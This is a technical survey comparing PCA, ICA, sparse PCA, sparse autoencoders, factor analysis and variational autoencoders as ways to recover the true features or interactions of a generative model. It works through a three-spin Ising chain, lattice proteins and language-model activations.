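# Feature extraction from generative models: sparse autoencoders and probabilistic latent-variable methods

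## What does it mean to recover the features of a generative model?

Feature extraction methods take many examples of something complicated, such as protein sequences or the internal states of a neural network, and describe each example as a combination of simpler components. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most. Sparse autoencoders, which have become popular for studying language models, are small neural networks that reconstruct each input from a few active units. Restricted Boltzmann machines are older neural networks that are also probabilistic latent-variable models. They fit a probability distribution in which unobserved variables account for patterns among the observed ones.

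All of these methods return components from any data, even data with no structure. The hard part is finding out whether those components match the ones that produced the data.

### Two meanings of "generative model"

In its first sense, a generative model is the process that produced the data. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used a process simple enough to write down. Their "lattice proteins" are chains of 27 amino acids that fold into a 3×3×3 cube, which allows 103,406 different folds. Each fold S brings certain pairs of sites into contact, and a standard table gives the energy of any two amino acids that touch. Adding these up over all contacts gives the energy E(v; S) of a sequence v in that fold. The probability that the sequence takes the fold is then

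P(v folds into S) = exp(−E(v; S)) / [sum of exp(−E(v; S′)) over all folds S′].

They chose one fold and sampled 36,000 sequences that each adopt it with probability above 0.995. Anyone can run an extraction method on these sequences and compare the result with the law that generated them.

In the second sense, familiar from current AI, a generative model is a trained network that produces text, sequences or images. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran web text through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and recorded its activations at layer 12 of 26. Each token (a word or piece of a word) yields a vector of 2,304 numbers, and the sparse autoencoder trains on these vectors, not on the text itself. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, early work of this kind on a one-layer language model found components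 that respond to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers.

Nobody has a list of a trained network's components to check extracted features against, and it is not settled that such a list exists. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, assume that hidden variables generate the data, but concede that this is somewhat controversial. The weaker view, that one can extract features from data whether or not those features generated it, has more support.

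### Features, latents and dictionaries

A true feature is a component that the generating process uses. For the lattice proteins, the obvious candidates are the 28 contacts of the chosen fold, but compiling the list takes some judgement. Tubiana and colleagues noticed that sites 1 and 26 often carry the same charge, although they do not touch in that fold. They do touch in a competing fold, and their like charges keep the sequence from folding into it. The sum in the denominator runs over all folds, so this constraint is part of the law, just as the contacts are.

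A learned feature is whatever the method returns: a direction, a weight vector or a region of the data space. The method also has an inner code, and each unit of that code is a latent (in a restricted Boltzmann machine, a hidden unit). A sparse autoencoder approximates a data point x as

x ≈ b + z1 d1 + z2 d2 + … + zm dm,

where b is a constant offset, the numbers z are the latents and the vectors d are the learned feature directions. Together the directions form the dictionary. Usage in the literature is loose. Peng and colleagues, for example, use "feature" for the value of a single latent.

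Dictionaries for language models usually contain many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Researchers make them this large because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network stores more features than the space has dimensions. A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the features in such a network must have directions that are not perpendicular, and these features interfere with one another.

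Superposition, which stores more features than there are dimensions, loses little information only when few features are on together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features f1 and f2 are each 0 or 1, independently, and each is "on" with probability p. The network stores both in one number, h = f1 − f2. A positive h means that f1 is on, and a negative h means that f2 is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, which happens with probability p², because h is then 0, just as when both are off. A decoder that clips negative values to zero therefore recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 95% when p = 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Three features also fit into a plane, at angles of 120°, and the clipping decoder recovers any one of them exactly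 if the other two are off. If all three are on equally, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from all three being off.

Sparsity can refer to two different properties. Activity sparsity means that each data point activates few latents. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents, of which between 80 and 320 were active on an average token, depending on the setting. Weight sparsity means that each learned feature involves few observed variables. In the restricted Boltzmann machine of Tubiana and colleagues, one hidden unit put most of its weight on sites 3 and 26, which touch in the folded protein. The machine's activity was also sparse, since a typical sequence strongly activated only about ten of its 100 hidden units.

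The usual sparse autoencoder encourages only activity sparsity. It penalizes the latents, so a direction can spread over all 2,304 coordinates without increasing the penalty. This is reasonable for a language model because a network's individual neurons need not line up with its features, whereas a site in a protein is a physical thing. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored on two neurons. Rotating the features by 45° makes each neuron respond to both, although the features are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

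### Interaction and correlation

An interaction is a direct dependence between variables in the distribution that generates the data. Two variables can be strongly correlated in the data without interacting.

Three spins are enough to show it. A spin is a variable that equals +1 or −1. Put three of them in a row and let

P(s1, s2, s3) be proportional to exp(J(s1 s2 + s2 s3)).

This is a very small Ising model, the model that physicists devised to study magnets. The coupling J rewards neighbours for agreeing. The product s1 s3 does not appear, so the two ends do not interact. With J = 1 the eight configurations have these probabilities (flipping all three signs changes nothing, so each row stands for two configurations):

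| s1 s2 s3 | s1 s2 + s2 s3 | Weight | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 2 | 7.39 | 0.388 |
| + + − | 0 | 1 | 0.052 |
| + − − | 0 | 1 | 0.052 |
| + − + | −2 | 0.14 | 0.007 |

Each spin averages zero, so the correlation of two spins is the average of their product. This is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 for neighbours and 0.76² ≈ 0.58 for the two ends. Antal, Droz and Rácz, in *Probability distribution of magnetization in the one-dimensional Ising model*, give the correlation between spins n steps apart in an open chain as tanh(J) to the power n.

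The end spins, s1 and s3, are correlated only because both depend on the middle spin, s2. When s2 is fixed, the law splits into a factor for s1 and a factor for s3, so the ends become independent. But a method that linked every pair with a correlation above 0.5 would link all three spins to each other, including s1 to s3. The link between s1 and s3 would be a false-positive feature, which is a learned feature that looks meaningful but matches nothing in the law. More data would not remove it, because the true correlation between s1 and s3 is 0.58.

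Biologists faced this problem when inferring which parts of proteins touch. Positions in contact tend to mutate together, but so do positions linked by a chain of contacts. Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, studied 2,546 pairs of bacterial signalling proteins and found 32 pairs of positions whose correlation stood out from the background. They then fitted a single probability model to many positions at once to estimate how much of each correlation came from a direct coupling. Nine of the 32 pairs had a strong direct coupling, while another 22 were correlated through networks of weak links. *How pairwise coevolutionary models capture the collective residue variability in proteins* (2018) extends the calculation to whole paths by chaining the direct probabilities link by link, much as 0.76 times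 0.76 gives 0.58 in the three-spin chain.

*From principal component to direct coupling analysis of coevolution in proteins* (Cocco, Monasson and Weigt, 2012) describes a quick approximation that reads couplings off the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the three-spin chain, the inverse has an entry of exactly zero for the two ends, which correctly shows that they don't interact directly. But the approximation overestimates the coupling between neighbours, giving 1.81 where the true value is 1.

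None of this helps if the middle spin is missing from the data, because an inferred interaction always depends on which variables the model includes. A pairwise model fitted to s1 and s3 alone reproduces their correlation of 0.58 with a direct coupling of 0.66. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017) raise this concern in *Inverse statistical problems* about an Ising model fitted to recordings of 40 cells in a salamander's retina. The model's couplings describe statistical dependencies rather than physical connections between the cells, and some of the correlations may come from cells that nobody recorded.

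### Scoring a recovery

When the true features are known, precision is the share of learned features that are correct, and recall is the share of true features that the method found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The correlation ranking above returned three pairs, two of them correct, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. A more cautious method that returned only the pair (1, 2) would have precision 1, recall 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67.

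Precision alone can make a method look better than it is. Tubiana and colleagues report that 49 hidden units of their machine focused on exactly two sites, and that 47 of those pairs were in contact, a precision of 96%. But the fold has only 28 contacts, so at least 19 of the 47 must repeat a contact that another unit already covers. These figures don't establish recall, the share of the 28 contacts that the units found.

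Precision and recall can also be measured for a single latent across many data points. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with planted features, matches each latent to the true feature it most resembles. Precision is then the share of the latent's activations on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active.

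The usual score for comparing learned directions with true ones is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Despite its name, it averages cosine similarities, which are 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm pairs learned and true directions one to one to maximize the total absolute similarity, and the MCC is the mean over those pairs. It leaves out unpaired true features, so it can be high even when the dictionary is too small to include them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for a benchmark with 16,384 true features, so even with a perfect MCC, three quarters of the features would not be found.

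Explained variance needs no true features at all, which is why it is available for real language models. If x̂ is the reconstruction of x, it equals

1 − (average squared distance from x to x̂) / (average squared distance from x to its mean).

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Explained variance depends on a dictionary's directions only through the reconstruction x̂. If we mix the directions with any invertible linear map and apply the inverse map to the latents, x̂ stays the same. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore achieve the highest explained variance.

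In the three-spin chain, for example, a dictionary with one direction per spin reconstructs every configuration perfectly, for an explained variance of 1, but contains no information about which spins interact. The single direction along which the spins vary most has weights 0.56, 0.61 and 0.56, and explains 80% of the variance. This direction is a collective mode, a pattern in which many variables move together because of their interactions. It is a real property of the chain and a useful summary of it, but one cannot tell from this direction alone that the end spins are uncoupled.

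Larger tests show the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with some features much more common than others, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on the result. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The choice of design therefore matters a good deal, even though explained variance did not reveal the difference. Conversely, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, the Matryoshka design had the best MCC but was poor at reconstruction.

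The stricter goal is identification. A feature is identifiable if the data distribution determines it uniquely, up to changes considered harmless. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as full only if the latents equal the true features, apart from their order and any spare latents that stay at zero. Others also allow a change of sign or scale. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature's value can be readable from the activations even when the dictionary remains undetermined, so readability is not enough for identification.

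Different dictionaries can give equally good reconstructions, so choosing between them requires another criterion. A method can require that few latents are active at once or that each feature involves few variables. It can also assume that the latents are statistically independent, or specify an explicit probability law that includes interactions. Each of these is an assumption about how the data arose, and each can be false for a given protein family or language model. The question is which assumptions let a method recover the parts that the model actually uses.

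## How do PCA, ICA, sparse PCA and sparse autoencoders choose their features?

All four methods describe a data point as a weighted sum of directions. They differ in the quantity they optimise and the constraints they impose. None of their objectives contains a term for interactions, so a learned feature matches an interaction only if the objective happens to fit the distribution that generated the data. The three-spin chain with J = 1, where only neighbours interact, is small enough to check this by direct calculation.

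### Principal component analysis

For data x with the mean subtracted, PCA's first component is the weight vector w that

maximises Var(w·x) subject to |w| = 1.

Without the constraint on length, a longer w would always give more variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) note in *Representation Learning* that a linear autoencoder, a network that passes the data through a small layer and then rebuilds them, learns essentially the same representation as PCA.

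On the chain, PCA gives these components:

| Component | Weights on s1, s2, s3 | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.56 | 2.41 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.43, −0.79, 0.43 | 0.17 | 6% |

The first component is the collective mode. The second involves exactly two spins, s1 and s3, which are the only pair in the chain without a coupling. Treating two large weights as the sign of a contact would therefore identify the wrong pair.

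PCA returns the direction (1, 0, −1)/√2 for any nonzero coupling strength J. Swapping the two ends of the chain leaves its distribution unchanged, so each component must either stay the same under the swap or change sign, and (1, 0, −1)/√2 is the only direction that changes sign.

When real features are correlated with each other, PCA also has to mix them, because its components are uncorrelated by construction. Tubiana and colleagues describe two patterns of charge in their lattice proteins. In one, charges alternate over sites 2, 16, 18, 23 and 25. The other combines a triangle of sites (1, 18 and 20) with the distant pair 3 and 26. The two patterns usually occur together, but in a small fraction of sequences they don't. PCA cannot give each pattern its own component, and its first component is roughly the sum of both. Another component captures the variance at site 24, which doesn't come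 from an interaction, since the site switches between two amino acids independently of the rest of the protein.

### Sparse PCA

In ordinary PCA, nearly every variable gets a nonzero weight in every component. In *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2006) call this an obvious drawback, since a component that combines thousands of genes is hard to interpret. Practitioners often set the small weights to zero, which can be misleading. An earlier method, SCoTLASS, keeps the PCA objective but caps the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm). A tight enough cap makes some weights exactly zero. However, the resulting optimisation problem is slow to solve, probably because it is not convex, and there is little guidance on where to set the cap.

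Zou and colleagues rewrote PCA as a regression problem instead. Their method rebuilds each data point from k weighted sums of its own variables, by minimising

Σ |x − (β1·x)α1 − … − (βk·x)αk|² + λ Σ |βj|² + Σ μj ‖βj‖₁,

where the first sum runs over data points, the vectors α have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and ‖β‖₁ is the L1 norm. The vectors β hold the sparse weights. If every μ is zero and λ is positive, the β vectors point along the ordinary principal components. Raising μ then pushes weights to zero. The algorithm alternates between two easy steps: with the α vectors fixed, each β is the solution of a standard penalised regression, and with the β vectors fixed, a matrix decomposition gives the α vectors. The λ term is needed when there are more variables than data points, as is usual with gene measurements. With the L1 penalty alone, the regression could select no more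 variables than there are data points.

Sparse components are generally correlated, so their variances overlap and can no longer be added together. Zou and colleagues correct for this by counting only the variance in each component that the earlier components do not predict.

Sparsity also has a statistical justification. According to *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* (2022), ordinary PCA can fail to converge on the right directions when there are about as many variables as data points, or more. Assuming sparsity can help if only a few variables matter. But that analysis is about estimating the subspace that the leading components span, and even a perfect estimate of it would not show which variables interact.

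In the chain, requiring perpendicular components can leave a coupling undetected. If each component may use at most two spins and, as in SCoTLASS, must be perpendicular to the others, the first component is a coupled pair, which is an improvement on PCA. This is because the sum of two neighbours, with weights (1, 1, 0)/√2, has variance 1.76, while the sum of the two ends has 1.58. But the other coupled pair, (0, 1, 1)/√2, is not perpendicular to the first. The best remaining choice is s3 alone, with variance 1, so no component captures the second coupling. The regression version does not require perpendicular β vectors, which removes this particular obstacle.

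Sparse PCA still has to compress its input. In the lattice proteins, one sparse PCA feature focused on sites 6 and 17 and another on sites 17 and 21, though neither pair is in contact. Tubiana and colleagues attribute this to the goal of reconstructing the whole sequence. The input has 540 numbers (27 sites with 20 possible amino acids each) and the method had 100 latents, so it grouped sites in whatever way reduced the reconstruction error, whether or not those sites interact.

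### Independent component analysis

ICA starts from a stronger assumption about where the data came from. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing how they were mixed. In general, the model is

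x = z1 a1 + z2 a2 + … + zn an,

where the sources z are statistically independent and the directions a are unknown. The number of sources equals the number of observed variables.

Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of two variables that take the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, but if one is nonzero the other must be zero. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it cannot detect such a dependence.

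ICA first uses the correlations between variables to whiten the data, which means transforming them so that all variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Suppose that two independent sources are each uniform on the same interval, so that their joint values fill a square. Mixing them with a1 = (2, 2) and a2 = (3, 1) stretches the square into a parallelogram. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but generally a rotated one, so only the angle of rotation is still unknown. PCA cannot find this angle, because whitened data have the same variance in every direction.

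To find the angle, ICA uses the fact that sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. A projection that mixes several sources will usually be closer to a bell curve than a projection onto one source, so ICA searches for the projections that are furthest from Gaussian. One measure of this is kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of a variable with its value for a Gaussian, but a few outliers can dominate it. Negentropy, the gap between the entropy of a Gaussian and that of a variable with the same variance, is better in theory and hard to compute. FastICA, the most widely used algorithm, relies on an approximation. On whitened data it

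maximises [E G(w·x) − E G(ν)]² subject to |w| = 1,

where E is the average, ν is a standard Gaussian variable and G is a fixed function such as G(u) = log cosh u. *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm* (2018) stresses that this is a surrogate for negentropy and not negentropy itself. With g = tanh, the derivative of G, each step replaces w by

E[x g(w·x)] − E[g′(w·x)] w

and rescales the result to length 1. To get several components, the algorithm keeps their outputs uncorrelated, either by finding them one at a time or by adjusting them all together after each step.

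Hyvärinen and Oja see an advantage in FastICA's ability to find both components with flat distributions and components with peaked, heavy-tailed ones. Tubiana and colleagues object that the choice of G biases the search towards one kind or the other. Both points can be true, because an objective can have optima of both kinds but much higher values for one kind.

Unlike PCA and sparse PCA, ICA has a theorem about when its answer is the true one. The result goes back to Comon in 1994, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full proof. If the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent, non-constant sources, and at most one source is Gaussian, then linear ICA is identifiable, meaning that the data distribution determines the sources up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift. This fails with two Gaussian sources. If z1 and z2 are independent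 Gaussians with variance 1, any rotation of them gives another pair with the same joint distribution, so no amount of data could reveal which pair was the original.

The theorem assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources. If they are not, FastICA still returns the most non-Gaussian projections it can find, which may be interesting but need not correspond to real sources. Bengio and colleagues doubt that a linear mixture adequately describes complex real-world data.

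Standard ICA also returns at most n components for n-dimensional data, because whitened data in n dimensions have at most n perpendicular directions. It therefore cannot recover every feature of a network in superposition. Its components are signed, and the positive and negative values of one component may mean different things. Liu and Han (2026), who apply ICA to language models in *ICA Lens*, inspect both sides when needed.

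### ICA on the spin chain

The chain does have three independent variables. They are the spin s1 and the two products p = s1 s2 and q = s2 s3, each of which is +1 when the neighbours agree and −1 when they disagree. These three values determine the configuration, and the law splits into three factors:

P(s1, p, q) = ½ × exp(p)/(2 cosh 1) × exp(q)/(2 cosh 1).

Each product equals +1 with probability 0.88, so all three spins point up with probability ½ × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.39, as in the earlier table. The products are also the interaction terms of the law, so a method that found the independent variables of this chain would also find its interactions.

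Linear ICA cannot return the pairwise products. If all three spins flip, every weighted sum of spins changes sign, but the products stay the same. Every weighted sum therefore has zero correlation with each product, and the best linear prediction of s1 s2 is its average.

No other set of three weighted sums is independent either. The eight configurations are the corners of a cube. Three independent variables with eight joint values must take two values each, so their joint values form the corners of a box. The only box with the right corners is the cube itself, so each source would have to be a single spin, but the spins are correlated. The identifiability theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes independent sources.

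FastICA still returns an answer, and on this chain it is better than PCA's. With G = log cosh, the objective is highest, at about 0.012, for the differences s1 − s2 and s2 − s3. Each difference is zero whenever the two neighbours agree, so its distribution is very peaked. The single spins are also local optima, but reach only 0.0035. The difference s1 − s3, PCA's misleading second component, has about the same value as a single spin but is not a local optimum. Maximizing non-Gaussianity therefore finds the coupled pairs here, although FastICA is not given the couplings.

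FastICA's components must be uncorrelated, but s1 − s2 and s2 − s3 have a correlation of −0.12. Once the algorithm has chosen s1 − s2, the nearest permitted direction to s2 − s3 has weights of 0.12, 0.88 and −1 on s1, s2 and s3, so it includes a small contribution from s1. This constraint is more harmful in the lattice proteins, where many patterns overlap. Tubiana and colleagues found that most of the important ICA features there spread over the whole sequence, much like those of PCA.

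The other problem is deciding which vector counts as the feature. Liu and Han distinguish a reading map, which turns the data into component values, from a writing map, which turns those values back into data. They compare the writing directions with the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The reading and writing directions coincide in PCA but generally differ in ICA. For the component s1 − s2, the reading weights are (1, −1, 0), which involve only the coupled pair s1 and s2. The writing direction is proportional to (1, −1, −0.76) and involves all three spins, because s3 tends to agree with s2. The dictionary alone therefore doesn't show that the component depends on only two spins.

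### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders drop the limit on the number of directions, and they do not require the directions to be perpendicular or the latents to be uncorrelated. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild each data point, so sparse autoencoders use activity sparsity to choose among them.

The idea comes from an older method called sparse coding. Given a dictionary, sparse coding finds the latents z of a data point by minimising

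|x − z1 d1 − … − zm dm|² + λ (|z1| + … + |zm|).

Sparse coding then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error and repeats. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise, as Bengio and colleagues explain, one could make every latent tiny and every direction correspondingly long, and the penalty would have no effect. Because sparse coding solves for all the latents jointly, it can pick the most suitable direction and set the latents for the others to zero, even if those directions also resemble the data point. The disadvantage is that it must solve a new optimisation problem for each data point.

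A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single fixed calculation, a shortcut known as amortised inference. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give, the encoder is

z = σ(W(x − b) + c),

where W is a matrix of encoder weights, b and c are constant vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then forms the reconstruction x̂ as the usual weighted sum, b + z1 d1 + … + zm dm. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions d together to minimise

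|x − x̂|² + λS + αA.

S penalises activity. A is an optional extra term that discourages "dead" latents, which never switch on.

On the spin chain, the best dictionary by this objective is a list of whole configurations, which doesn't show which spins interact. This dictionary has eight latents, one for each configuration of the three spins. The dot product of two configurations is 3 if they are identical and at most 1 otherwise, so an encoder with a suitable threshold can activate only the matching latent, and reconstruction is perfect. If S is the sum of the latents and the directions have length 1, the penalty is √3 ≈ 1.73 for every data point, compared with 3 for a dictionary with separate latents for "up" and "down" at each spin. No perfect reconstruction can have a penalty below √3, because each configuration is a vector of length √3 and a sum of vectors is never longer than their combined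 lengths.

Real dictionaries are far too small to memorise every input, but they can still merge features that often occur together. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "golden retriever". Both are present with strength 1 on golden retrievers, and only "dog" is present on other dogs. Two latents, one for each direction, would have a total activity of 2 on a golden retriever, while a single latent for the combined direction needs only √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the combined latent responds to golden retrievers and the "dog" latent responds only to other dogs. This failure is called feature absorption, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list it among the difficulties that sparse autoencoders have with hierarchical features.

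### Variants of the sparse autoencoder

In the standard L1 design, S is the sum of the latents' absolute values, so it penalises how strong a latent is as well as whether it is on. If a data point contains a single feature of strength c, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction, the autoencoder minimises (c − z)² + λz. For features stronger than λ/2, the minimum is at z = c − λ/2, so they come out too weak by λ/2. Weaker features disappear.

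Three variants avoid this by changing how latents switch on. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each data point and sets the rest to zero, without a penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, so k is only the average number of active latents per data point. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A penalty on the number of active latents keeps the thresholds from falling too low.

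The table shows what each rule does to the same encoder outputs for two tokens:

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK drops a strong latent from token A and keeps a weak one for token B because it keeps the same number of latents for each token. BatchTopK and JumpReLU select the same latents in this example, but they can differ because BatchTopK's cutoff depends on the other tokens in the batch. Users therefore normally replace that cutoff with a fixed threshold after training.

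Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss instead. They order the latents and divide them into nested groups, for instance the first 100, the first 1,000 and all of them. Each group must reconstruct the data by itself, and the loss adds up their errors. This is meant to put general concepts early in the list and to counteract absorption. If the first group contains a latent for "dog" but none for "golden retriever", that group reconstructs golden retrievers better when the "dog" latent is on.

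Matching Pursuit picks the direction that best matches the data point, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what is left, for k steps in total. It has no separate encoder. Subtracting before each new pick matters when directions overlap. Suppose d1 and d2 have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the data point is exactly d1. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 whose encoder measured the match with each direction separately would set the latents to 1 and 0.8, and the reconstruction would overshoot. With Matching Pursuit, nothing would be left to match after d1 was subtracted, so the latent for d2 would stay at zero.

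That flexibility can be a disadvantage if the dictionary is wrong. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matching Pursuit improved reconstruction by using the interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

### Two meanings of "sparse autoencoder"

Tubiana and colleagues also tested what they call sparse autoencoders, but these differ from the ones in language-model research. Theirs penalize the weights and use a code smaller than the input. The table compares them with the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B.

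| | Protein sequences, 2019 | Language model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is sparse | Weights | Activity |
| Input size | 540 | 2,304 |
| Number of latents | 100 | 73,728 |
| Latents per input dimension | 0.19 | 32 |

The protein version used the same weights for encoding and decoding. Its noisy form replaced 20% of the amino acids in each sequence with random ones and learned to restore the original. Tubiana and colleagues describe the model as a nonlinear variant of sparse PCA, and like sparse PCA, it favors representing a whole sequence with a few latents.

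Their comparison also included a method called sparse dictionaries, with a penalty tuned so that about ten latents were active per sequence. This is sparse coding, so it is closer to what language-model researchers mean by a sparse autoencoder. But it too had only 100 latents for 540 inputs, far fewer than language-model designs use. The 2019 results for "sparse autoencoders" therefore apply to a relative of sparse PCA, not to the large dictionaries with sparse activity that now have the same name.

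## How do probabilistic latent-variable models represent interactions?

PCA, ICA, sparse PCA and sparse autoencoders return directions. A probabilistic latent-variable model also assigns a probability to every possible data point, including points absent from the data. An interaction is a property of a probability distribution, so one can calculate the interactions a fitted model implies, even if none of its parameters is a coupling.

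For two spins, the calculation holds all the other variables fixed and compares the four joint states of the pair:

J = ¼ ln [P(+ +) P(− −) / (P(+ −) P(− +))].

The normalising constant cancels, so the ratio can be computed from the weights in the table for the spin chain. With the middle spin up, the ratio for the two ends is 7.39 × 0.135 / (1 × 1) = 1, and its logarithm is zero. For s1 and s2 with s3 up, the ratio is 7.39 × 1 / (0.135 × 1) = 54.6, which gives J = 1. *Inferring Higher-Order Couplings with Neural Networks* (Decelle, Navas Gómez and Seoane, 2025) generalises this to variables with any number of states and to groups of any size. The method averages the log-ratio over the settings of the other variables. If the log-ratio varies with those settings, the pair also takes part in interactions of three or more variables.

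### Factor analysis

The oldest of these models is factor analysis. As *Algebraic approach to maximum likelihood factor analysis* (2024) sets it out, each data point is

x = μ + Wz + noise,

where the common factors z are uncorrelated with variance 1. The noise is independent across the observed variables, and each variable has its own noise variance. The covariance matrix of the data is then WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is diagonal and holds the noise variances. Only W can produce covariance between two different variables, so shared variation has to go to the factors, while variation that belongs to one variable can go to its noise. PCA has no separate place for private variation, which is why it gave site 24 of the lattice proteins a component.

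In the spin chain, a single factor with weights 0.76, 1 and 0.76 and noise variances 0.42, 0 and 0.42 reproduces all three correlations exactly. Since s2 has no noise, the factor is s2 itself, the spin through which the two ends are correlated. But all three spins have large weights, so someone who looked only at which weights are large would not learn that the ends are uncoupled.

The result depends on letting each spin have its own noise variance. Probabilistic PCA, a special case of factor analysis (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019, *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*), requires the same noise variance for every spin. With one factor, its best fit to the chain has weights 0.81, 0.88 and 0.81 and a noise variance of 0.30. Because the equal-noise assumption is wrong here, the inverse of the fitted covariance matrix implies a false direct coupling of 0.93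 between the ends, almost as strong as the 1.01 it implies between neighbours.

Another problem with two or more factors is that different weights can produce the same covariances. Suppose two questionnaire items about anxiety have weights of 0.8 on one factor, and two items about sleep have weights of 0.8 on another. Rotating the factors by 45° gives every item weights of 0.57 or −0.57 on both, but both versions fit the data equally well. Analysts therefore choose a rotation by a separate criterion, usually what *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) calls simple structure. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) explains that a factor is easier to interpret if it has its own distinct set of variables. This criterion favours sparse weights, so it recovers the true factors only if their weights really are sparse.

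Even with W fixed, a factor may not have a unique value for a given data point. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) shows how to build alternative factors by adding a component that is uncorrelated with the data. If the data predict a share R² of a factor's variance, this component accounts for the rest and can have either sign. The two resulting factors have correlation 2R² − 1, so at R² = 0.5 they are uncorrelated, yet both satisfy the model equally well.

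### Variational autoencoders

Factor analysis can only mix its factors linearly. (A mixture of factor analysers, which fits a separate factor model to each region of the data, is one way around this.) A variational autoencoder (VAE) keeps independent Gaussian latents but passes them through a neural network, the decoder, to get the distribution of x. The likelihood of a data point is an integral over all values of z, and with a neural network inside it there is usually no formula for the result. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, maximise a lower bound instead:

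log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder. Like a sparse autoencoder's encoder, it is a single fixed network, but it returns a mean m and a standard deviation s for each latent instead of one number. The average E is over latents drawn from q, so the first term is higher when the model reconstructs x well from noisy codes. The KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior p(z), the distribution of the latents before observing any data. For one latent it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²), which is zero only at m = 0 and s = 1. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between q and the true distribution of z given x, so a better encoder tightens the bound.

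Training requires the gradient of an average over random draws. Kingma and Welling write each draw as z = m + sε, where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation, and ε comes from a fixed standard Gaussian. The distribution of ε doesn't depend on the parameters, so ordinary gradient descent works.

Posterior collapse occurs when the encoder returns the prior for some latent whatever the input, so that the latent carries no information. Lucas and colleagues studied linear VAEs, which can be solved exactly, and found that the bound adds no local maxima that the likelihood of probabilistic PCA doesn't already have. This is evidence against the common explanation that the KL term causes collapse by pulling the encoder towards the prior. Collapse in these models depends instead on the decoder's noise variance σ². A principal component with variance λ gets a weight vector of length √(λ − σ²),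 or none if λ is below σ². On the spin chain, whose components have variances of 2.41, 0.42 and 0.17, a linear VAE would use two latents with σ² fixed at 0.3, one at σ² = 1, and none above 2.41. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the model should learn σ² along with its other parameters. In their experiments, gradually phasing in the KL term, a popular remedy, usually only delayed the collapse.

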